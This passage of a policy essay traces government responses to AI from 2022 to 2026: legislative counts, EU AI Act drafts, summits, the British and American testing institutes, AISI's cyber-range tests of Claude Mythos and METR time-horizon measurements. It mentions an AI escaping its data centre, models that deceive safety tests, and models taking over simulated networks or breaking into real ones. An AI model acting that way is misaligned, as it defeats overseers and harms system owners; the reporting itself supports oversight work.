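Such accounts deserve some suspicion, because a demonstration makes a better story than a briefing paper and politicians like to seem in touch. But they help to separate the effect of companies releasing their systems from the effect of the best-known one happening to work in language, which the hopeful view treats as a single cause. Fake photographs and cloned voices are not the output of chatbots, and people can find them unsettling without reading anything. Like ChatGPT's text, though, they came from tools that companies had let the public use, and anyone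 could judge the results. Reed's list suggests that public release mattered at least as much as language did.

### How much of the rise would have happened anyway

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted mentions of the phrase "artificial intelligence" in the legislative records of 80 countries. Mentions rose 74%, from 1,247 in 2022 to 2,175 in 2023. Members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI-related bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. The report cautiously links both increases to ChatGPT, but the only evidence it offers is the timing.

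But attention had already been rising for years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) puts mentions in 2022 at nearly 6.5 times their 2016 level, an average growth of about 37% a year. At that rate, there would have been about 1,700 mentions in 2023. The actual total was 2,175, so the earlier trend would have produced roughly 460 of the 928 additional mentions, or about half. This estimate is crude because the two editions cover slightly different countries and the growth was probably uneven.

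Congress changed much more abruptly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023. If the number had kept growing at its average rate from 2017 to 2022, it would have reached about 23 in 2023, so almost all of the increase was a break from the trend. The increase has mostly lasted, with 102 witnesses in 2025.

The worldwide count of mentions also kept rising, from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, an increase of 21%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). The 2023 figure is lower than in the previous edition because the institute now covered fewer places and counted each legislative session only once, however often AI was mentioned in it. Its 2026 policy chapter has no such count, so 2024 is the latest year in the series.

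ChatGPT has three main rivals as an explanation for the break in 2023.

GPT-4 is the most plausible alternative explanation. The pause letter used it as its threshold, and its jump in capability probably disturbed researchers more than a chat interface did. It was released in the middle of the period when public concern rose, so the surveys can't separate its effect from ChatGPT's. But most people who used GPT-4 did so through a chatbot, and VentureBeat's timeline shows that the rush began before GPT-4's release. A leading AI conference banned ChatGPT from paper submissions in January, and Google and Microsoft announced competing chatbots in February. Without ChatGPT, GPT-4 would probably still have frightened many experts, but it is much less likely that it would have led to crowded hearings within two months.

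The expert letters must have had some effect, since von der Leyen and the twelve parliamentarians referred to them. But the Future of Life Institute had also published an open letter in 2015, whose many signatories included Stephen Hawking and Musk, and no comparable run of hearings followed. The 2023 letters reached politicians who had just seen the technology for themselves. Some of the signatories had also changed their minds because of what they saw, so the letters were themselves partly a result of the new chatbots.

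Governments had also been preparing for years. Canada published the first national AI strategy in March 2017, and by the start of 2024 there were 75, according to Stanford HAI. Of those, 24 dated from 2019 and only eight from 2023. These strategies can explain why officials were ready to respond, and perhaps much of the steady growth before 2023, but most were too old to explain a sudden break.

### The European law that was already half written

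The drafts of the European Union's AI Act are better evidence than any of these counts, because they show what legislators thought about general-purpose models before and after ChatGPT.

The European Commission published the first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI systems by their intended use. Software that screened job applicants, for example, counted as high-risk and faced strict requirements. The draft's main requirement for chatbots was that users be able to tell they were dealing with a machine. A large language model has no single intended use, so the developer of a model like GPT-3 would have had few obligations unless somebody turned it into a high-risk product.

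Specialists noticed the gap well before the public had heard of ChatGPT. In November 2021 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a compromise text that mentioned general-purpose AI for the first time, chiefly to say that such systems fell outside the law unless someone adapted them to a regulated use. The governments' next version, developed during 2022, would instead have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes, with the Commission to work out the details later. National representatives settled that text in November 2022, before ChatGPT launched, so they can't have written it in response. Ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after the launch.

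In June 2023, Parliament proposed separate duties for developers of *foundation models*, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. These developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, whatever their customers did with the models. Developers of systems that generate text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Negotiators agreed on a final version in December. It put basic duties on developers of all general-purpose models. Developers of the models that posed the greatest risk had stricter duties, including testing and reporting serious incidents.

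Officials in Brussels had been arguing about general-purpose models for a year before ChatGPT launched, so it didn't alert them to the subject. After the launch, though, they were prepared to demand more. In 2023 they wrote duties for developers into the law itself, instead of deciding the details later as they had planned in 2022.

Attention also brought opposition. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own promising model developers. The process was slow even though a draft law already existed. According to Stanford HAI, the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, two years and eight months after the launch of ChatGPT.

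### Barnett's case against an inattentive humanity

In November 2023 Matthew Barnett argued, drawing on the year's events, that many stories about AI catastrophe had relied, usually implicitly, on what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. Under this assumption, society either fails to notice the danger until it is too late or notices and does nothing serious about it. One of his examples was a 2022 scenario in which an AI system tries to escape from its data centre and news coverage fades as quickly as it would after an oil spill.

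Barnett thought this was now implausible. He pointed to the pause letter, the extinction statement, the congressional hearing, the heavy press coverage, Biden's executive order on AI and the British government's safety summit. The most persuasive part of his argument is that all this happened while AI was fairly harmless and had hardly affected the economy. If people responded so quickly to a chatbot, they would presumably respond more strongly to systems that did real damage. He also thought the timing suggested that progress in language models was the main cause, and that campaigning by people worried about AI was a minor one.

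He gave three reasons to expect this to continue. First, people think ahead and often listen to well-informed experts. Second, AI capabilities would grow continuously and noticeably over years, leaving time to study the failures of particular models. Third, people naturally care about not being killed by AI, so the issue doesn't need a particular group to push for it.

Barnett then gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt AI safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. For example, developers might have to test a model rigorously in a simulation, question it after altering its internal numbers, or use a second model as a lie detector. He was answering a sceptic who expected governments never to require tests that a deceptive model couldn't fool, though Barnett did not claim that any of these methods would be foolproof.

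Attention doesn't guarantee competent action, and Barnett accepted much of this objection. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about indifference. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks even when nobody was infringing any copyright. Some critics of the law argue that it discouraged research on computer security. But Barnett believed that governments would correct their policies as evidence accumulated, and on this point his critics have had the stronger case so far.

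Legislators talked far more about AI in 2023 than in 2022 but passed fewer laws on it. Stanford HAI counted 30 AI-related laws worldwide in 2023 and 40 in 2024. Both totals were below the record set in 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT was released. Laws take time to pass, so the drop proves little by itself. In the United States, Congress passed one of the 181 AI-related federal bills proposed in 2023.

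American policy did not become steadily stricter either, although Barnett had expected it to. The Trump administration revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and turned federal policy towards removing constraints on AI developers. State legislatures continued to regulate, passing 150 AI-related laws that year by Stanford HAI's count, compared with fewer than ten in 2020. The most relevant of these laws, California's SB 53, requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, but does not require them to look for deception.

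Barnett's forecast has not failed, because only about three of its eleven years have passed. If the chance of such a rule were spread evenly over the period, his own numbers would imply a 53% to 78% chance that none would exist by now. The lack of a rule so far should therefore lower confidence in him only slightly. The reversal of 2025 should lower it more, because he had expected regulation to tighten as the models improved.

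Barnett was right that people would pay attention before a disaster forced them to, which surprised many who had thought about the problem for years. His second reason has held up less well as a general rule, because capabilities can grow continuously without the public noticing if it doesn't see the models.

### Whether the alarm came too early

Some people who took the danger of AI seriously worried that efforts to raise awareness of it might have been too successful too soon. One of them made this argument in mid-2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk.

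The writer thought AI capable of threatening human existence was most likely more than ten years away, and perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but lay colleagues were getting the impression from press coverage that it was close. Politicians and scientists had staked their reputations on the warning. In the writer's scenario, people would by 2028 have had several years of useful AI and some ordinary harms, but no extinction, and the excitement of 2023 would look silly. The dangerous period would only then be starting, and officials who remembered the first alarm would be harder to persuade a second time.

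As with the flood gauge in Nebraska, an earlier alarm is more likely to be false, and people who have heard enough false alarms may stay at home. In the formula, an alarm that comes too early lengthens W but may also lengthen R when the real danger arrives. The writer did not conclude that the warnings had been a mistake, but advised saying openly that nobody knew when the danger would come, not gloating about having won the public debate, and cooperating with researchers who studied the harms AI was already causing.

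Readers disagreed about whether belief would wear out. One replied that AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 even if the danger was decades off, so the people who had raised the alarm would look early rather than foolish. Another thought the public would enjoy the benefits of impressive and apparently harmless systems and lose patience with predictions of doom.

The surveys so far support the first reader. If the public had tired of the warnings, concern should have fallen after 2023, but it was 52% both that year and in June 2026. The share of Americans who were more excited than concerned slipped from 10% to 9%, and the expectation of job losses rose. People may have stopped believing that AI could cause extinction and started worrying about work and privacy instead, but that change would not show up in answers to the question about general concern.

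Political concern about AI did cool, at least in some countries. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris that 60 countries had endorsed. But the American government justified its change of course by citing dominance and innovation, as one would expect if it feared losing a race. It could have had that fear without thinking that the alarm of 2023 had been false. The American public has not become more at ease. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. That share rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans, so many people may have been judging whichever party was in power.

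## 2023 to 2026: what safety institutes, summits and laws did with the time

Governments could respond to the alarm of 2023 mainly by negotiating with one another, hiring people to test AI models, or passing laws. The negotiations and hiring began within a year of ChatGPT's launch, but most of the laws took about three years or more to come into force.

### Four summits

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had reached an agreement there. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. Officials agreed to this remarkably quickly, less than a year after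 ChatGPT's launch, but the declaration had no deadlines or penalties. SiliconANGLE's *28 countries sign Bletchley Declaration on AI safety* (2023) reported that South Korea and then France would host the next meetings.

The Seoul summit in May 2024 produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, said they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own threshold and could change it later. Ten countries and the EU agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network. China took part in the summit but did not sign the ministers' statement.

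France called its February 2025 meeting the AI *Action* Summit. The United States and Britain refused to sign its declaration for very different reasons. The United States wanted less attention to danger, and Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Britain wanted at least some kinds of danger treated more seriously. Its government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

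By the time India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, safety was one subject among several. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a non-binding declaration, and that the week was "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. Three more countries joined later, bringing the total to 91. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes voluntary principles arranged under seven pillars, with an emphasis on sharing AI's benefits widely. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists secure and trusted AI as one of the pillars, alongside others such as economic growth, science and wider access to AI resources.

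The number of signatories had roughly tripled since Bletchley, but signing had become easier. Many of the newcomers have no frontier developer to regulate and are understandably more worried about being left out of AI than about losing control of it. The American signature is weak evidence that the United States has changed its mind since Paris, because it committed the country to almost nothing.

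Safety returned to the agenda later in 2026, after AI agents had broken into real computer systems. In September, several heads of state jointly called for control of frontier models. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, wanted more immediate action. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for pressure on developers to immediately limit *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI.

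Britain will lead the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the group to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI that November. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* lists the four guardrails he proposes: human control, openness by developers, oversight by independent experts, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he accepted the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. President Trump has called worldwide regulation of AI a "globalist scheme", so even then there may be no compact with American support.

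### The British and American institutes

A *safety institute* is a government body that tests advanced AI models. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The British institute is part of the science department, and the American one is part of the Commerce Department. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten other countries, many of them set up with British help.

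Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. In February the British one became the AI Security Institute (AISI), with more emphasis on crime and national security. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, told Parliament that this was not the retreat from more speculative dangers that it appeared to be. In his letter about the institute, he cited an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. AISI has continued to study loss of control.

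The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In April 2026 officials hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also been its acting director since.

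The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this will lead officials to alter or soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think it might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, but more influence and money would do little for the public if the findings remain unpublished.

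Britain's autumn 2026 Budget included another £120 million for AISI, in a package of more than £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing leading technical people into government on lower salaries than companies pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Several other national institutes use Inspect, the testing software that AISI wrote and gave away.

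AISI has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model, and Parliament would have to legislate to change that. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1, a recent model that Anthropic said was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

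Access resumed 17 days after the press first reported the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Reuters, 2026) reported the reversal. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was cautious about how long it would last, telling Bloomberg that anyone who relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

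The interruption was short, and there is no sign that a disaster went undetected during it. But the best-funded institute of its kind lost access because a foreign government asked two companies to withhold it. AISI can see what the public can't only while American companies agree and the American government doesn't object.

### How AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview

The institute's best-known test was of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Anthropic gave AISI early access to the model, and the institute tried to establish whether it was a real step up in hacking ability and, if so, where the danger lay. AISI had given models the same tests of cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models instead of relying on Anthropic's description.

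Testers began with *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the model has to break into a vulnerable system and retrieve a piece of text hidden there. They range from beginner to expert level, and each attempt clearly succeeds or fails. Mythos solved 73% of the expert challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

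A model that can do individual hacking tasks may still be unable to carry out a whole attack, so AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and taking full control of it requires 32 steps. Mythos took control in three of its ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever done so. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called this a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

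With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using a 95% confidence interval. The Decoder points out that the simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network or monitoring it for intruders. The testers had also told the model to attack, so the result measured its capability, not its inclination to attack unprompted.

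Even so, the institute published its findings within days of Anthropic's announcement, and ministers acted on the news about Mythos. According to PoliticsHome, the government wrote an open letter urging businesses to plan and rehearse their response to serious incidents, and the security minister invited technology firms to help build AI for national cyber defence. These measures were modest, but such a letter needs no new law and is useful even if the threat turns out to be smaller than expected.

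### How quickly the results changed

By May the AI Security Institute had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

The improvement from three successes to six could easily be luck. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. The success on the second range, Cooling Tower, is better evidence because the earlier version had never completed it. It supports AISI's broader point that large gains don't always require a new model release, and people who reassessed Anthropic's models only at new releases would have missed this one.

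Long attacks are also unusually sensitive to small gains in reliability. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally difficult and that one failure ends the attempt. To complete the range 30% of the time, a model must succeed at about 96.3% of individual steps. To complete it 60% of the time, it must succeed at about 98.4%, so a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of successful attacks. Real models can retry failed steps, so these figures are only illustrative, but they help explain why a model can seem harmless in one test and complete the whole attack in the next.

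AISI also estimates how quickly models are becoming able to complete longer cyber tasks on their own, measuring a task's length by the time a human expert would need. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute first found that length doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Over a year, task length grows about 2.8-fold if it doubles every eight months and about 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. A new rule that gives companies a year to prepare will therefore probably apply to much more capable models than the ones that prompted it.

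*Open-weight* models are ones that anybody can download and run, so their developers cannot withdraw them. The AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern continues, officials who learn of a dangerous ability when a company releases a closed model have about half a year before anybody can download a model with similar abilities. That is a short time in which to repair a country's computer systems, but it is a much more usable warning than the general impression that chatbots keep getting better.

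### Whether this warning needed public chatbots

Only a small group of organisations could have given this warning by trying Mythos. A minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and a related model, Fable, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The tests would also have worked on a model the public had never heard of, because a capture-the-flag challenge is scored on whether the model retrieves the hidden text.

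Language made the testers' work easier, though, because they could give each new model the same written instructions and read what it did at each step. An RL agent trained from scratch usually learns one kind of task in one environment, so testers might have to build a new test for every agent. This made language models useful to specialists, but it doesn't show that the public needed access to them.

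Public chatbots do much more to explain why governments hired testers at all. Britain and the United States created their institutes within a year of ChatGPT's launch, when ministers and voters were suddenly talking about AI. Specialists had known about language models for years before that, but no government had built an institute on this scale. A government could have done so without the public excitement, since countries employ people to study many threats the public never sees. Public attention probably also encouraged companies to cooperate, because refusing a test is more embarrassing when people are worried about the product.

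Grabo argued that there is no warning until the analyst has conveyed it to the person who must act, and the institutes' record on this is mixed. When a member of Parliament asked which companies had given AISI early access to their latest models, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government doesn't give a running commentary on models it is testing. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Secrecy about unreleased models is often necessary, and a busy institute can't meet everyone, but without a meeting the committee has to rely on newspapers for information.

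The institute's message reached the top of government later that year. AISI's two directors wrote to the prime minister on 29 November 2026, and the government published the AI Security Institute (2026) letter on its website the next day, exactly four years after ChatGPT launched. The directors were highly uncertain, but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham repeated the warning to a committee of MPs the same day and said that the salience of AI had grown unbelievably quickly since he took office in July. The news that summer was full of AI agents breaking into computer systems, so those incidents contributed at least as much to the letter's prominence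 as anyone's experience with a chatbot.

### When the laws arrived

The first binding rules were China's regulations on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. They applied to services offered to the public, which makes sense if the concern is what citizens will read, but they exempted systems that companies developed without releasing, which citizens can't see.

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went further in this respect by requiring developers to tell the government when they were training an exceptionally large model and to share the results of their safety tests. But Biden had acted without Congress, so his successor could revoke the order on his own. Trump did so on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

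States and the European Union have moved more slowly, but they have passed laws that are harder to undo. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The duty therefore applies before a model is released, although the developers do the assessing. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028, which should reduce the reliance on developers' own accounts.

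In the EU, developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table counts the months from ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, to the nearest month.

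| Response | Date | Months | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | August 2023 | 9 | Binding, for public services |
| US executive order | October 2023 | 11 | Withdrawn in January 2025 (month 26) |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 11 | Voluntary |
| Seoul company commitments | May 2024 | 18 | Voluntary |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 | Binding |
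| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 | Binding |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 39 | Voluntary |
| EU enforcement powers | August 2026 | 44 | Binding |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 49 | Binding once in force |
| Manchester compact | November 2027 | about 60 | Proposed |
| Illinois audits | from 2028 | 61 or more | Binding once in force |

Each figure combines the recognition delay R with the response time P, because it runs from the day the public could see the trend.

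Britain hosted the first summit and built the strongest institute, but it has no law on frontier models, so the table does not list it as a legislator. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", with AISI providing evidence about risks. That works well for software that reads medical scans, but it is harder to apply to a model that escapes its developer's control before anyone has put it to use. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, but the government said this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). A pending cybersecurity bill would help the victims of AI-assisted hacking by requiring providers of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, but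 it would put no duty on the companies that train the models.

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. Democrats won a large majority in Congress in November 2026. Rob Wiblin, a podcaster at 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from AI, attributes the win partly to voters' anger about AI. His *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* explains why a strong law would still be difficult to pass. Democrats have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Overcoming a filibuster takes 60 senators, so four Republicans might be enough to bring a bill to a vote. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need to win over 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

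Wiblin thinks narrower measures could pass, such as better protection against model theft or a requirement that companies report incidents to Congress. He cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. If he is right, a lack of public awareness is no longer the obstacle.

### What governments have to show for it

On a favourable reading, governments spent these years building things they could not have improvised in an emergency and can now expand. When Mythos appeared, AISI had three years of comparable results, staff who knew how to interpret them, and working relationships with the companies. California already had a channel for incident reports, and New York and Illinois can copy and strengthen its law. None of this would exist if politicians had waited for an AI system to do real damage.

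A critic would answer that most of the time went on promises. Three of the four summits produced unenforceable declarations, and at the other, in Seoul, companies set their own limits. Apart from Biden's order, which lasted fifteen months, no American or EU rule on catastrophic risk from frontier models was enforceable until SB 53 took effect, 37 months after ChatGPT's launch. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is also voluntary.

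A few governments can now measure dangerous abilities far better than in 2022, sometimes before a model's release. They have gained much less power to prevent a release or to stop the company that made a model from using it internally. AISI could report that Anthropic's Mythos model had taken over a simulated network, and British firms could use that information to prepare. But AISI had no legal power to stop Anthropic from releasing the model to everyone the next morning.

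## 2024 to 2025: progress that chatbot users did not see

AISI tracked AI's progress by giving models difficult tasks, while most people judged it by using a chatbot. Chatbot use was a reasonably good guide until about mid-2024. After that, much of the improvement came in mathematics, programming and long technical tasks, so someone who used a chatbot for recipes and emails could easily miss it.

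In a TIME essay, *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, Lovely (2025) argued that AI was still progressing but that its progress had "become invisible to most people". On 20 December 2024, OpenAI had announced its o3 model, which set record scores on several of the hardest technical tests. François Chollet, who helped create one of those tests and had a reputation as a sceptic, called o3 a genuine breakthrough. Many mainstream news sites never mentioned it. In a companion post, *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, Lovely recalled that the day after the announcement, headlines in the *New York Times*, *WIRED*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg suggested that progress was slowing.

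Those headlines had some basis. In November Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said that making models bigger no longer produced proportional gains. Reporters had noticed this method running into trouble just as companies were switching to another.

### Why better reasoning barely changed an ordinary chat

The newer method produced *reasoning models*, language models that work through many intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with RL, rewarding correct answers. This works best for tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as solving an equation or writing code, and less well for tasks like writing a wedding speech, which a computer can't easily score.

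Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who tested ChatGPT in its first week, made a similar point in an essay with Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl. Willison (2024) summarised the essay in *Is AI progress slowing down?* the day before OpenAI announced o3. The three argue that giving a model more computation when it answers helps with problems that have clear correct answers, such as coding and mathematics. It should help much less with translation into a language whose idioms the model never learned, because the model can't work those out by thinking longer.

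Most ChatGPT conversations were not about mathematics or code. According to The Information, a usage study by OpenAI found that coding made up 4.2% of ChatGPT use, compared with 36.9% for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Programmers also reach OpenAI's models through other products, so the 4.2% figure understates how much people used those models for code. But if a chatbot already answers 95% of a user's questions well enough, even a perfect successor can improve only the other 5%.

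Few people used the stronger models anyway. Willison (2025) quotes figures that Altman gave in August 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5, showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1% before the launch to 7% afterwards. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives the same figures and reports that the share among paying Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24% over the same period. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) presented the 1% as the share of free users who had queried a reasoning model before GPT-5, but Altman was counting users per day. He didn't give the share who had ever tried one, which was probably higher. Even so, before the launch, about 93% of Plus subscribers did not use the reasoning models they were paying for on a typical day.

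Usage rose because GPT-5 came with a *router*, software that automatically sent harder questions to a reasoning model. Free users had the router for four months. In December, OpenAI removed it for them and for subscribers to its cheapest plan, Gizmodo reported in *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users could still select a reasoning model by hand, but the default was the fastest and cheapest model.

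The Decoder, citing *WIRED*, reports that reasoning models could take minutes to answer, which had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day. Reasoning also cost OpenAI more. OpenAI said these users preferred the ordinary chat experience, which is compatible with both the delay and the expense being factors. OpenAI had released the stronger models, which answered in plain language, but most users still didn't see what the models could do. They had little reason to wait several minutes when a quick answer was enough.

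### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a non-profit, tests what AI models can do on their own. Its measure, the *time horizon*, doesn't depend on how impressive a chat feels. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Like AISI, METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it.

To find a model's horizon, METR collects tasks of very different lengths, mostly in software and research, and measures or estimates how long each takes a human expert. It then has the model attempt them and fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the point where the curve crosses 50%. For any other success rate *p*, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula

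T(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where β describes how steeply success falls with length. At a success rate of 80%, the formula multiplies *h* by (1/4)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% one.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the horizons of earlier models on a larger set of tasks. The results changed quickly across three models released over nine months in 2025. The figures are 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets.

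| Model | Released | Old task set | New task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The intervals are very wide. METR had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and had timed people on only five of them. In March 2026 it also corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The fivefold rise in nine months may therefore have been fourfold or sixfold, but progress did not level off.

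Specialists who trusted METR's trend would also have expected too little. Early in 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models was doubling about every seven months (196 days). Extending that trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes would have predicted about 158 minutes for a model released when Opus 4.5 was. METR's January estimate for Opus 4.5 was twice that, and METR put the doubling time for models released since 2024 at 89 days. Some of the difference may be measurement error, and METR warns that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes. Still, horizons on the specialists' best-known chart were rising faster than its published trend line, and METR later raised its launch estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

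The fitted curves also help explain why users noticed so little. On the older task set, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, compared with 173 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly earlier OpenAI model for programmers. But Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, compared with 32 for the OpenAI model, according to a METR statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*.

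Putting both pairs of numbers into the formula gives each model's predicted success rate at other task lengths. On tasks that take a person eight hours, Opus 4.5 would succeed about 43% of the time and the older model about 30%. On five-minute tasks, Opus 4.5 would succeed about 91% of the time and the older model about 95%. These are rough estimates from a small set of tasks, but a person who gave both models only five-minute tasks would have concluded that AI had stopped improving or got slightly worse.

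### The summer when AI seemed to stall

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 after weeks of publicity, and many people were disappointed. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, summarised his *New Yorker* article about whether existing AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while". He noted that within days more than 4,000 users had signed a petition to bring back an older model, GPT-4o. Georgetown University's *Professor Cal Newport Featured on NPR's All Things Considered* reports that he also told NPR's listeners that GPT-5 was not the transformative technology they had been promised.

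Newport attributed the large improvements in GPT-3 and GPT-4 to OpenAI's training larger models on more text. When that began to yield less, he said, companies turned to refining models they had already trained, which he compared to souping up a car instead of building a better one. The models' scores on particular tests rose, but he saw no more large leaps in practical ability. Lovely largely agreed with Newport about where the gains were, but thought that gains in programming and research mattered more than anything a typical user would notice, because they could speed up AI development.

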